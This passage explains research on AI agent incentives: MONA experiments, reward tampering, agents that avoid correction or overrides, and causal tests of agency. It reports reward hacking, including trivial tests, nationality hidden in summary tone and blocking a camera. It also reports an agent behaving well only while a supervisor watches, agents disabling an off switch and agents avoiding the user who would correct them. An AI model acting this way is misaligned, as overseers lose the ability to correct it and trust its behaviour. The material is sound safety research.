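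The task example shows how approval restores foresight. An overseer who would always put the task off until step 3 would score waiting at −8. At step 1 the agent compares −3 for doing the task with −8 for waiting, so it does the task. Copying the overseer would have given a reward of −8. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in general, if $f$ is the reward the overseer would expect to get after the action, the agent does at least as well as the overseer. If the overseer's policy is optimal, so is the agent's.

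The improvement has limits. In the orchard, an overseer who would turn back on the hill path but continue in the lower row gives the path an approval of 0 and the lower row an approval of 2. Adding the immediate rewards of 0 and 2 brings the totals to 0 for the path and 4 for the lower row, so the robot chooses the lower row and never discovers that the path is worth 4.5. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent could discover this by trying the path and continuing.

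### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In two of them, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, performed two-step tasks. Both methods used the same rewards in these tasks, but only ordinary reinforcement learning credited the first step with the reward from the second.

In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then code, which earned reward for passing them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. After about 500 training updates, the ordinary agent had learned to write trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on tests that neither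 agent had seen.

In the other language task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that the "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their finances only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

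The ordinary agent exceeded this limit while almost never triggering the monitor. It wrote more negative summaries of applicants of one nationality, then used the tone of the summary to decide. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application. The MONA agent stayed at about 0.4, and the same change did not affect it.

In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid the nationality in the tone. The researchers suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, which made it easier to find the method of hiding it in the tone.

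The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Each box earns a reward of 1, so an agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. Agents that optimised over one step, with approval based on the intended behaviour, did not learn to block the camera. Blocking became more common as the horizon grew. When the researchers added errors to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, agents with some horizons performed well without blocking the camera.

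To test whether MONA worked only because its agents never found the trick, the researchers started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent stopped blocking it and learned to push in a single box, which shows that MONA also changes which behaviour training rewards.

### What the method gives up

Using the immediate update instead of the full one can prevent useful discoveries as well as reward hacks. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts. An agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty finding it, because an overseer who doesn't see the point of a move won't approve of it. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems, but recommend it for future ones whose plans people can't evaluate.

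Training on an action's actual outcome, instead of the overseer's prediction of it, would also reward plans that succeed for reasons the overseer didn't foresee, including hacks. In another version of the loan experiment, approval depended on the decision a separate, fixed model made after being given the summary. The agent learned to influence that model through the summary's tone, and the hacking returned. If the overseer waited for the final reward and used it to calculate the approval, MONA would become ordinary reinforcement learning.

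MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

A short horizon also doesn't rule out every multi-step hack. An agent may take the first step of one because that step happens to earn reward or approval, and then exploit the situation it has created. Performance also doesn't change in a regular way as the horizon gets longer. In a small problem that Farquhar and colleagues constructed, an agent that optimises over one step gets a total reward of 91, while an agent that optimises over two steps gets −91.

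The original Camera Dropbox experiments used approval calculated from a policy that already solved the task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing it with approval learned from examples. One classifier estimated the probability that behaviour was intended, another estimated the probability that it was a hack, and the approval was the difference. The results for exact approval and ordinary training below come from data that the original researchers released, not from a new full run:

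| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The absence of hacking in the last row is only weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of the new results come from single runs. Blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes takes more skill than pushing in one box, which this agent rarely managed. Heath notes that with longer training, the agent could either learn the intended behaviour or start hacking again.

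## Agents whose reward function can change

MONA stops an agent from planning for later rewards. Another approach lets the agent plan any distance ahead but changes the reward function it uses to judge the future. This matters when developers update the reward function while the agent is running, for example by training it on people's feedback. The agent may then be able to block an update or make one itself.

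*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer. The agent works out how to write its own update, after which its reward is always at the maximum.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function in use at step $t$, and $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ the reward it gives to state $S_t$. At step $k$, a standard reinforcement learning agent maximises

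$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t)\Big]$$

where $m$ is the last step. Each reward comes from the function in use when the reward arrives. The agent can therefore raise the total by reaching better states or by changing the function. In the influence diagram, the second option is the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, which bypasses the state.

Current-reward-function optimisation replaces this objective with

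$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)\Big]$$

Only the index on $\Theta$ differs. At step $k$, the agent predicts future states and scores them all with its current reward function. Switching later to a function that gives higher rewards would not raise this score, and the agent cannot alter $\Theta_k$ because it is already in place when the agent acts. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea for Gödel machines, which are programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

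The agent has to apply the reward function itself, not a learned prediction of its reward. Many agents learn from experience to predict the reward signal. If such an agent accidentally tampers with its reward and receives a high reward, accurate predictions will link tampering to high reward, which gives the agent a reason to tamper again.

### Why one machine needs several agents

A one-agent diagram works for the standard agent because it maximises the same sum of rewards at every step. Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent chooses its action at step 1 to maximise reward according to $\Theta_1$, and its action at step 2 to maximise reward according to $\Theta_2$. If both decision nodes and all the utility nodes belonged to one agent, the diagram would show the agent maximising the sum of the rewards under $\Theta_1$ and $\Theta_2$, which neither action is chosen to do.

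Everitt and colleagues model a single machine as two agents in a multi-agent influence diagram. Agent 1 owns the first decision and the utility nodes $R^1_t = R(S_t; \Theta_1)$, and agent 2 owns the second decision and the utility nodes $R^2_t = R(S_t; \Theta_2)$. Both agents' rewards depend on the same states $S_t$, but use different reward parameters.

These agents are like the successive selves in the task example, except that the first action can influence $\Theta_2$ and so change what the second agent wants.

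An agent whose reward function can change may undo its own work. For example, it may spend several steps pushing rocks into a goal area while it is rewarded for rocks, then several more removing them to make room for diamonds once it is rewarded for diamonds instead.

### Two kinds of planner

The formula fixes how the agent scores future states, but not which later actions it expects when it predicts those states. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two possibilities, in which TI stands for time inconsistency:

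- A TI-considering agent predicts that each later action will serve the reward function in use at that time.
- A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it controlled all later actions and could make them serve its present function.

The first agent plans like the sophisticated person in the task example, and the second plans like the naive person. Designers may make an agent TI-ignoring on purpose, even if it could predict the change in its reward function.

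A TI-considering agent needs backward induction over every combination of state and reward function that might arise. A TI-ignoring agent only compares whole policies under its current reward function, so it does not have to predict how that function will change.

In the diagram for the TI-considering agent, one path gives agent 1 a reason to care about the next reward function:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R^1_3$$

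The first action can affect the second reward function, which determines what the second action will aim for. The second action affects the last state, which agent 1 scores with $\Theta_1$. The best second action for agent 1 is therefore one that serves $\Theta_1$, and agent 1 can secure it by keeping the reward function as it is. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would generally protect their goals for this reason.

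Preserving the reward function here means preserving the choices it leads to. Agent 1 would have no reason to prevent an update that doubled every reward, because the same actions would remain best.

The TI-ignoring agent's diagram replaces the real second action with a hypothetical one that agent 1 chooses to optimize for $\Theta_1$. As a result, no directed path runs from the first action through $\Theta_2$ to agent 1's utility nodes, so the agent has no reason to protect or change its reward function.

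*The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes generally from this work that an agent has an instrumental reason to modify human enforcement that stands between it and its goal. When people enforce a goal by correcting the reward function, only a TI-considering agent has this reason. A TI-ignoring agent could still have a reason to interfere with people who physically block its path, since the blocking affects which states it reaches.

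### Three assumptions

The diagrams leave out certain arrows, and the conclusions depend on those arrows being absent in reality.

For both kinds of planner, the reward function must be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the agent's code and would cooperate only with agents that value cooperation, the agent might rewrite its reward function to win their trust.

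The reward function must also be *uninformative* about how the world works. Suppose a user quickly repairs a damaged reward function if the route to the diamonds is open, but doesn't repair it if the route is blocked. A TI-considering agent might damage its reward function to find out whether the route is open. A TI-ignoring agent has no such reason to damage it, provided it plans as though it will never observe the later reward functions.

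Finally, the reward function must be *state-based*, meaning that the score for a future step may depend on the state at that step but not on the reward function in use at that step. A function would break this rule if it gave a bonus at every step where its successor contained a certain line of code. Even a TI-ignoring agent would then have a reason to insert the line.

Everitt and colleagues expect many real systems not to fully satisfy these assumptions, so designers have to judge case by case how much the violations matter.

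### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues apply the theory to a small gridworld, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designers want diamonds in a goal area. At each step the reward is

$$\Theta^{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

Each of the two values is either $+1$ or $-1$, which makes four possible reward functions. The agent starts with the wrong one, which rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If it walks over the square where the user stands, the user corrects both values. For each value, the grid also has a square that flips the value's sign when the agent steps on it.

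The reward per step depends on the function in use:

| In the goal area | Starting function | Corrected function | Both values $+1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One rock and one diamond | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An optimal standard agent sets both values to $+1$ and then collects both rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, changing the values raises its reward from 0 to 2 per step.

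An optimal TI-considering agent leaves the value squares alone, avoids the user and collects rocks. Its current reward function gives −1 per step for a diamond in the goal area and 1 for a rock. The agent predicts that its successors would collect diamonds after a correction, so a detour around the user is worthwhile.

An optimal TI-ignoring agent takes the most direct route to the rocks, which leads past the user. It plans to keep collecting rocks afterwards, so it has no incentive to avoid being corrected. Once the user has corrected its reward function, the agent collects diamonds, as the designers intended.

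The TI-ignoring agent succeeds here partly because of where the user stands. It doesn't seek correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would collect rocks. If a value square lay on its shortest route, it would step on the square and reverse its own goal. A TI-considering agent that started with the correct function would avoid the square. That agent would be the safer choice if accidental changes to the function were more likely than a mistake in the original.

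An agent that ignores future corrections can also do damage that those corrections cannot repair. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that can start an unstoppable diamond-making process and whose user will soon stop rewarding diamonds. A TI-ignoring agent starts the process anyway, because its current reward function rewards diamonds.

### Learning a fixed goal

A third design avoids the conflict between steps by giving the agent one goal throughout. The agent treats the reward function its designers intend as fixed but unknown, and the user's corrections as evidence about it. The diagram then needs only one agent, because every action serves the same reward function. In the gridworld, an agent that trusts the user visits the user as soon as possible to learn what to collect.

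Such an agent can also prepare for goals it doesn't yet know. But it has an incentive to gather information, and might do so by unacceptable means, such as interrogating the user by force. Its designers also have to specify in advance how the user's behaviour relates to the intended goal. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn from experience that this specification is wrong.

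In a variant that relaxes this requirement, the agent predicts which reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and then optimises that function. In the gridworld, the harmless policy might be to go to the user and stay there, which would lead to a function that rewards diamonds.

### When a supervisor overrides the agent

Supervisors can also change an agent's later behaviour by overriding its actions, without changing its reward function. An agent may plan for these overrides or ignore them, as with changes to its reward function. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, examined which of these responses common learning algorithms produce.

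A modified-action Markov decision process adds to the usual model a function giving the probability that each action is carried out, which can depend on the current state and the agent's whole policy. It covers cases such as a supervisor who blocks dangerous moves or damage that makes a robot's movements unreliable. Kenton and colleagues later redrew the model with mechanism nodes, as a test case for working out which variables are an agent's decisions.

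Several of the algorithms keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total discounted reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$. After receiving reward $r$ and reaching state $s'$, they move the estimate towards a target:

| Algorithm | Target | Next action $a'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$ | The one with the highest estimate |
| Virtual Sarsa | $r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$ | Drawn from the agent's own policy |
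| Empirical Sarsa | $r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$ | The one actually carried out |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa calculate their targets as if nobody will override the agent's next action. Langlois and Everitt prove that both converge to the policy that would be best if nobody ever overrode the agent, as long as the agent keeps experiencing every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa uses the overridden action in its target, so it learns to avoid states where overrides reduce its reward. It still ignores a possible override of its current action, and in some problems it has no stable policy to converge to.

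Evolution strategies, the fourth method in the study, test variations of a whole policy and favour those that receive more reward. They can respond to overrides in any way that raises reward, including by making the policy look acceptable to a supervisor.

The main experiment gave each agent a choice between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. Completing the task properly earned 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function earned 1 more in either place. Before the agent acted in reality, a supervisor checked what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a reward of −3. Ten percent of the time, the environment sent the agent to the place it hadn't chosen.

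All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the same policy. The expected rewards below follow from the rules, without discounting:

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

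An agent that chose reality and completed the task honestly in both places would get a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies got more by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because they made the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

Two further tests showed that ignoring overrides is not always desirable. In one, the agent could disable an off switch that a supervisor might use to stop it. In the other, it could drink whisky, which gave a small reward but then made many of its actions random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

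Designers can get the right behaviour in both tests by choosing what the algorithm records. If they record the action the drunken agent intended, instead of the one it carried out, Q-learning treats the random movements as part of the environment and learns to avoid whisky. They can still record the supervisor's interventions as the agent's own actions, so that the agent ignores them.

Researchers had found a difference between Sarsa and Q-learning in earlier experiments, and attributed it to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or about another one (off-policy). Virtual Sarsa counts against this explanation, since it is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning. The difference depends instead on whether the algorithm's target includes the effect of overrides.

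Everitt and colleagues infer that some versions of Sarsa may naturally be TI-considering and that Q-learning may naturally be TI-ignoring. These experiments support that inference only by analogy, because the supervisor changed the agents' actions, not their reward functions. The environments were also very small.

### A later test with changing rewards

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested current-reward-function optimisation on neural networks that learn from rewards. The reward function in their agents is a learned model, so any new experience can change what the agent values. Their method treats each experience as a proposed change:

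1. Copy the agent and train one copy with the new experience and another without it.
2. Predict how each trained copy would behave.
3. Score both predictions with the reward model and value estimates that the agent has now.
4. Keep the experience only if including it does not lower the score.

This resembles TI-considering planning, because the agent predicts how a change would affect its later behaviour and judges the result by its current values. If the scores are always within $\epsilon$ of the true values, the method rejects every experience that would lower true performance by more than $2\epsilon$.

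One of the seven tests was a new version of rocks and diamonds. At each step, the agent earned 1 for every diamond in the goal area and lost 1 for every rock there, but a switch raised the observed reward for a rock to 10. An ordinary learner ended up exploiting the switch. In all seven tests, the new method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

The agents first needed experience that contained no reward hacking. For this version of rocks and diamonds, the researchers collected that experience in a copy of the environment without the switch. In another gridworld, 300 training steps of such experience were enough for every run to avoid the hack. Without any, the method did no better than an ordinary learner.

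The researchers also tried a simpler method, in which they froze the reward model after the initial training and accepted all later experience. The resulting agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tests, including rocks and diamonds, so comparing copies wasn't necessary in most of these environments. The comparison did help in a test where a supervisor was sometimes absent, because the frozen model was inaccurate there and the agent without the comparison performed far worse.

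The comparison works only if the agent looks far enough ahead. Comparing the agent's behaviour before and after a single training update did not stop it from learning to hack. One update barely changes behaviour, and by the time the behaviour does change, the agent's estimates already favour the hack. An agent that protects its values only against sudden changes can therefore still lose them gradually.

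All of these agents began with roughly the right values, so protecting them helped. In the original gridworld, the agent begins with the wrong values, and a TI-considering agent protects those too. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poor starting model can entrench bad preferences, but the tests did not include a user who tries to correct such a model.

### A small payment for a new goal

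Critics of TI-ignoring agents point out that anyone could change such an agent's goal by offering it a tiny reward. Suppose the agent expects to keep one diamond in the goal area for ten more steps, for a total reward of 10. Someone could get it to accept a new reward function that rewards rocks and penalises diamonds by offering it 0.01, measured by its current reward function.

The agent plans as if its later actions will still serve its present reward function. It therefore values accepting at 10.01 and refusing at 10, so it accepts. Its successors then replace the diamond with a rock. If they do so immediately, the outcome is worth $-10 + 0.01 = -9.99$ under the present function. A TI-considering agent would foresee this and refuse.

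The objection follows from a result that Everitt, Filan and colleagues had already proved in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They studied "ignorant" agents, which judge the future by their present utility function and assume that they will keep their present policy. Such an agent assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in how it modifies itself, so it is indifferent to any modification, and the smallest incentive decides which plan it chooses. The paper gives accidental self-damage as the main risk of this indifference.

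This doesn't contradict the claim that a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function. The agent takes the payment because it is valuable, and the change to its reward function is a side effect. In the diagram, the benefit of accepting reaches the utility nodes through the state, not through $\Theta_2$. But the objection shows that having no reason to change the reward function is weak protection, since many actions could change it by accident or as part of someone else's plan.

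The agent's indifference to changes in its reward function makes it easy to bribe, but also easy to correct. In the example, a TI-considering agent would give up almost 20 units of reward to prevent the change, even if the change were a correction by its designers. An agent can resist every unwanted change and accept every legitimate one only if its design includes a way to tell them apart, which the basic versions of both planners lack.

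Designers could add a penalty for accepting a change from anyone but the user. A penalty of 1 would make the agent refuse the payment of 0.01, but not a payment of 2. Everitt and colleagues suggest a similar penalty for stepping on the value squares, but they leave open whether designers could specify one reliably in a more complex environment, where many events might alter the reward function. They observe that an agent could be TI-considering about some of its components and TI-ignoring about others. If authorised updates and other changes affected separate components, the agent could ignore the authorised updates and guard against the other changes.

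Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, state a more general condition that applies to the payment. Removing an agent's reason to influence something keeps that thing safe only if it is *stable*, meaning that actions with other purposes are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but not when handled clumsily. A reward function on a well-isolated computer may be stable in this sense, but not if someone can pay the agent to replace it.

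Their experiment used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where readers' interests are not stable because even random recommendations change them. They selected recommenders by how well each would have done if readers' interests had not responded to its recommendations. This removed the reward for changing those interests and slowed the change with little loss of accuracy, but the interests still drifted.

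## When several decision nodes count as one agent

In the diagrams so far, the modeller decided which decision nodes belonged to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues propose a way to settle this by experiment. They start from the idea that an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

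Whether some systems count as agents depends on whether the process that created them is included. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would not adapt. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, a reinforcement learning system counts as an agent while it is training, but generally not once its policy is frozen.

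### The causal test

An experimenter changes one mechanism node, in a way that the system can learn about, and watches whether other mechanisms change in response. The procedure is as follows:

1. For each pair of variables, including mechanism nodes, hold all the others fixed, change the first and see whether the second changes. If it does, draw an arrow from the first to the second.
2. Take an arrow from the mechanism of a variable $W$ to the mechanism of a variable $V$. Make every variable that $W$ directly affects ignore its inputs, and check whether $V$'s mechanism still responds to $W$'s.
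3. Undo that change. Make every variable that $V$ directly affects ignore its inputs, and check whether $V$'s mechanism stops responding.
4. If the arrow passes both checks, it is a terminal arrow. Label $V$ a decision and $W$ a utility.
5. Assign to one agent all the decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect, directly or through a chain, whichever way the arrows point.

The first check separates what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. The mouse on the ice adapts its rule to the chance of slipping, but it would stop if its position no longer affected whether it found the cheese, so the arrow from the position's mechanism is not terminal. The arrow from the cheese's mechanism is terminal, because finding the cheese leads to nothing further in the diagram. The second check confirms that the mouse adapts because of the effects of its choice.

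Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- The decisions and utilities of each agent form one connected group, and no utility connects two agents' groups.
- Agents maximise expected utility in every situation, whatever the experimenter changes.
- An agent that is indifferent between several rules always picks among them in the same order, so it never switches without a reason.
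- Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows into them.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its inputs in any way.

The first assumption is partly a convention. If two sets of decisions serve unconnected utilities, the test cannot distinguish one agent who made both sets from two agents who made one each. Kenton and colleagues count two agents in this case, so a person whose choices at work and at home had no utility in common would count as two.

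### Results for some familiar systems

Decisions at two steps count as one agent if they serve the same utility. Kenton and colleagues show this for the model in which a supervisor can override an agent's actions. The decision rules at both steps respond to the mechanism of the same utility node, so terminal arrows connect them. The orchard robot is also one agent, because the last reward matters for both of its decisions.

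Some learning systems consist of two agents. In an actor-critic system, the critic estimates the reward for each possible action, and the actor chooses an action using those estimates. Suppose the critic estimates 4 for left and 6 for right. The actor goes right, because its utility is the critic's estimate for the action it takes. The critic's utility measures how accurate its estimate is, so if the actual reward is 5, the critic's utility is $-(5-6)^2 = -1$.

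The critic's rule responds to changes in how actions lead to rewards, but the actor's rule does not if the critic's is held fixed, because the actor's utility depends only on the critic's estimate. Each has its own utility, and no terminal arrow connects them. Together, they steer the environment towards high rewards. A modeller who drew the actor as a chance node would wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence its environment, because the critic's own objective is only to predict.

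The test fails for a human and a robot that share a utility, a case that violates the first assumption. In an assistance game, the human knows what they want, and the robot has to infer it from what the human does. Each makes two decisions, and all four respond to the same utility node, so the test merges the human and the robot into one agent.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition based on sufficient recall, which requires that an agent's relevance arrows form no loop, might separate such agents. The assistance game has a loop because the robot's best response depends on how the human signals, and the human's best signal depends on how the robot responds. If one agent could not have such a loop, these decisions would have to belong to at least two agents.

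They leave the details to future work, and a simple version of the repair would create new errors. The forgetful agent in the matching example also has a loop between its two rules, so this version would wrongly split it into two agents. It would also fail to separate two people who share a goal and always know everything the other has seen and done, because their rules form no loop.

The test can also miss an agent. Suppose Ann's action affects only Bob's utility, while Bob's action affects both his own utility and Ann's. Ann could benefit by adopting a rule that leads Bob to change his rule. But the test checks for utilities downstream of an agent's action, and Ann's utility is downstream of her rule but not of her action, so the test labels her action and her utility as chance nodes.

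### Applying the test to the task example

Kenton and colleagues do not discuss agents whose preferences change over time. They do not report the results in this part, which are derived from their definitions.

The person in the task example has two decisions, since they have no choice at step 3. The diagram has a cost node for each step, with a value of 3, 5 or 8 if the person does the task then and 0 otherwise. As before, the person halves later costs. To test one rule, the experimenter holds the other fixed and changes one cost at a time:

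| Change | Rule held fixed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 cost from 3 to 5 | Wait at step 2 | At step 1 the person switches to waiting, since 4 is less than 5 |
| Step 2 cost from 5 to 7 | Do the task at step 2 | At step 1 the person switches to doing it, since 3 is less than 3.5 |
| Step 3 cost from 8 to 5 | Wait at step 2 | At step 1 the person switches to waiting, since 2.5 is less than 3 |
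| Step 2 cost from 5 to 3 | Wait at step 1 | At step 2 the person switches to doing it, since 3 is less than 4 |
| Step 3 cost from 8 to 11 | Wait at step 1 | At step 2 the person switches to doing it, since 5 is less than 5.5 |

All five arrows are terminal. The costs affect nothing else in the diagram, and the person would have no reason to adapt if their choices did not affect the costs. Both rules respond to the costs at steps 2 and 3, so the whole diagram forms one connected group. By this test, there is one agent, even though the person's preferences at the two steps conflict.

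This happens because the test detects whether a rule responds to a utility, but not how much weight the utility gets. The resulting diagram also mispredicts what the person will do. In a one-agent diagram, the agent maximises the unweighted sum of its utilities, so if the task were still undone at step 2, it would accept a utility of −5 to avoid one of −8. The person waits instead, which violates the second assumption, so the proof does not apply.

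Now suppose the modeller also draws the two step objectives:

$$J_1 = -\big(c_1 + \tfrac12 c_2 + \tfrac12 c_3\big), \qquad J_2 = -\big(c_2 + \tfrac12 c_3\big)$$

Here $c_k$ is the cost at step $k$, and arrows run from the costs to the objectives. The costs now matter to the person only through their effect on the objectives. They become chance nodes because the person would no longer adapt to them if they did not affect the objectives.

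The objectives $J_1$ and $J_2$ become the utilities. If the weight on later costs in $J_1$ fell from 1/2 to 1/4, and the person were sure to wait at step 2, waiting at step 1 would count as 2 instead of 4, so the person would wait. If the weight in $J_2$ rose from 1/2 to 1, waiting at step 2 would count as 8, so the person would do the task then. With the other step's rule held fixed, neither step's rule changes when the other step's objective changes. By this test, the two steps therefore belong to different agents, as in the game between successive selves.

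A person who considers only immediate costs counts as two agents even without the extra nodes. An immediate fine of 4 for waiting at step 1 changes only the rule at step 1, and a fine of 6 for waiting at step 2 changes only the rule at step 2. No decision responds to the cost at step 3, so that cost becomes a chance node.

### Dependence on the chosen variables

The number of agents the test finds doesn't measure conflict between steps. Someone who discounts exponentially never wants to abandon their plan. But if the modeller draws a separate objective for each step, the test also counts them as two agents, because an experimenter could change one objective without changing the other.

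A modeller could avoid this by drawing one objective whenever a single objective predicts the choices at every step. The exponential discounter would then be one agent, but the person in the task example would still be two, since no fixed weighting of the costs predicts how they respond at both steps. This rule would count a time-consistent decision-maker as one agent and a time-inconsistent one as several, but it is not part of the test.

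Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to include a variable only if it is clear how to measure and intervene on it, and they apply this to mechanisms too. Separate objectives therefore make sense if someone could change how the agent weighs costs at step 2 without changing how it weighs them at step 1. This is easy in a program that stores a separate discount factor for each date, but it is harder to say what the corresponding experiment on a person would be.

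The label of a node depends on what else is in the diagram. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. If the diagram includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if the modeller leaves out correctness instead. Each description is reasonable for some purpose. Similarly, an actor-critic system becomes one agent that pursues reward if the diagram leaves out the critic.

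*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection, that nothing defines what makes a variable a mechanism. Suppose a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes to it. A modeller can draw this with ordinary variables alone or treat some of them as mechanism nodes. The two drawings describe essentially the same causal model, but the test finds an agent only in the one with mechanism nodes.

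They propose a measure that needs no mechanism nodes. It is the improvement over random guessing when one predicts a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility function with some level of skill. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, its score is

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln \tfrac12 \approx 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the maximum for a choice between two actions. For several decisions, the measure adds up the improvements.

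This measure also depends on the chosen variables. MacDermott and colleagues note that a deterministic language model would always get the maximum score for pursuing the text it writes, since for any text there is a utility function that fits it perfectly. The measure is also based only on the behaviour that occurs, so it can miss a conflict between steps. The naive person in the task example waits twice and does the task at step 3, and a single utility function that ranks doing it at step 3 highest predicts this perfectly. To reveal the conflict, an experimenter would have to change the costs or remove an option, as in the causal test.

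Changing a decision rule can mean two different things. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes a prisoner's dilemma between two agents that run identical source code. Changing one agent's compiled program leaves the other agent unchanged, while changing how the code compiles affects both. The same ambiguity arises when one program acts at two steps. An experimenter who edits only the copy running at step 2 treats the steps as having separate rules, whereas one who edits the source treats them as sharing a mechanism, like the decisions at the absentminded driver's two exits.

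### Time-slice rationality

Agreeing that two decisions belong to one agent doesn't settle whether the agent makes a mistake if, at the second decision, it abandons the plan it made at the first. This question arose with the three loans in the money-pump argument. Many theorists excuse two prisoners who both defect, but philosophers disagree about whether one person who abandons a plan can be excused in the same way.

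Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that the norms of rationality apply to time slices, where a time slice is a person at one moment. On this view, the relation between two slices of one person matters no more to rationality than the relation between slices of two people. This is a claim about norms, and Hedden does not say that people are literally made up of momentary parts.

The view has two components. *Synchronicity* holds that the attitudes a person should have now do not depend directly on the attitudes they have at other times. *Impartiality* holds that a person should treat their beliefs about their own past and future attitudes the same way as their beliefs about other people's attitudes.

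One argument for the view uses a machine that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and creates exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco:

1. Each duplicate's present evidence settles what she ought to believe.
2. Nobody has to know whether either duplicate is the original woman in order to work this out.
3. A norm that tied a person's beliefs to their own earlier beliefs would apply to a duplicate only if she were the original woman.
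4. The basic norms of rationality therefore do not refer to identity over time.

The other argument does not need duplicates:

1. What a person ought to believe depends on their perspective on the world.
2. Their perspective at a given moment consists of their mental state at that moment.
3. Their past beliefs therefore matter only through the traces they have left in that mental state.

Hedden supports this with an example from Frank Arntzenius. A coin toss decides whether a traveller reaches a city through the mountains or by sea. Anyone who comes by sea has their memory of the journey replaced on arrival with a false memory of the mountains. A traveller in the mountains can be sure of the route while walking it. On arrival, they would have the same memories whichever route they had taken, so they should give each route a probability of 1/2. But under the standard rule for updating beliefs,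 they should remain certain, because they have learned nothing new about the route.

The article deals only with belief, but Hedden defends the general view in the book *Reasons without Persons* (2015). In the task example, this view implies that the plan from step 1 does not by itself give the person a reason to follow it at step 2. Waiting is then rational, because it is better by their standards at that point. At step 1, they should predict this choice just as they would predict someone else's, which makes them a sophisticated planner.

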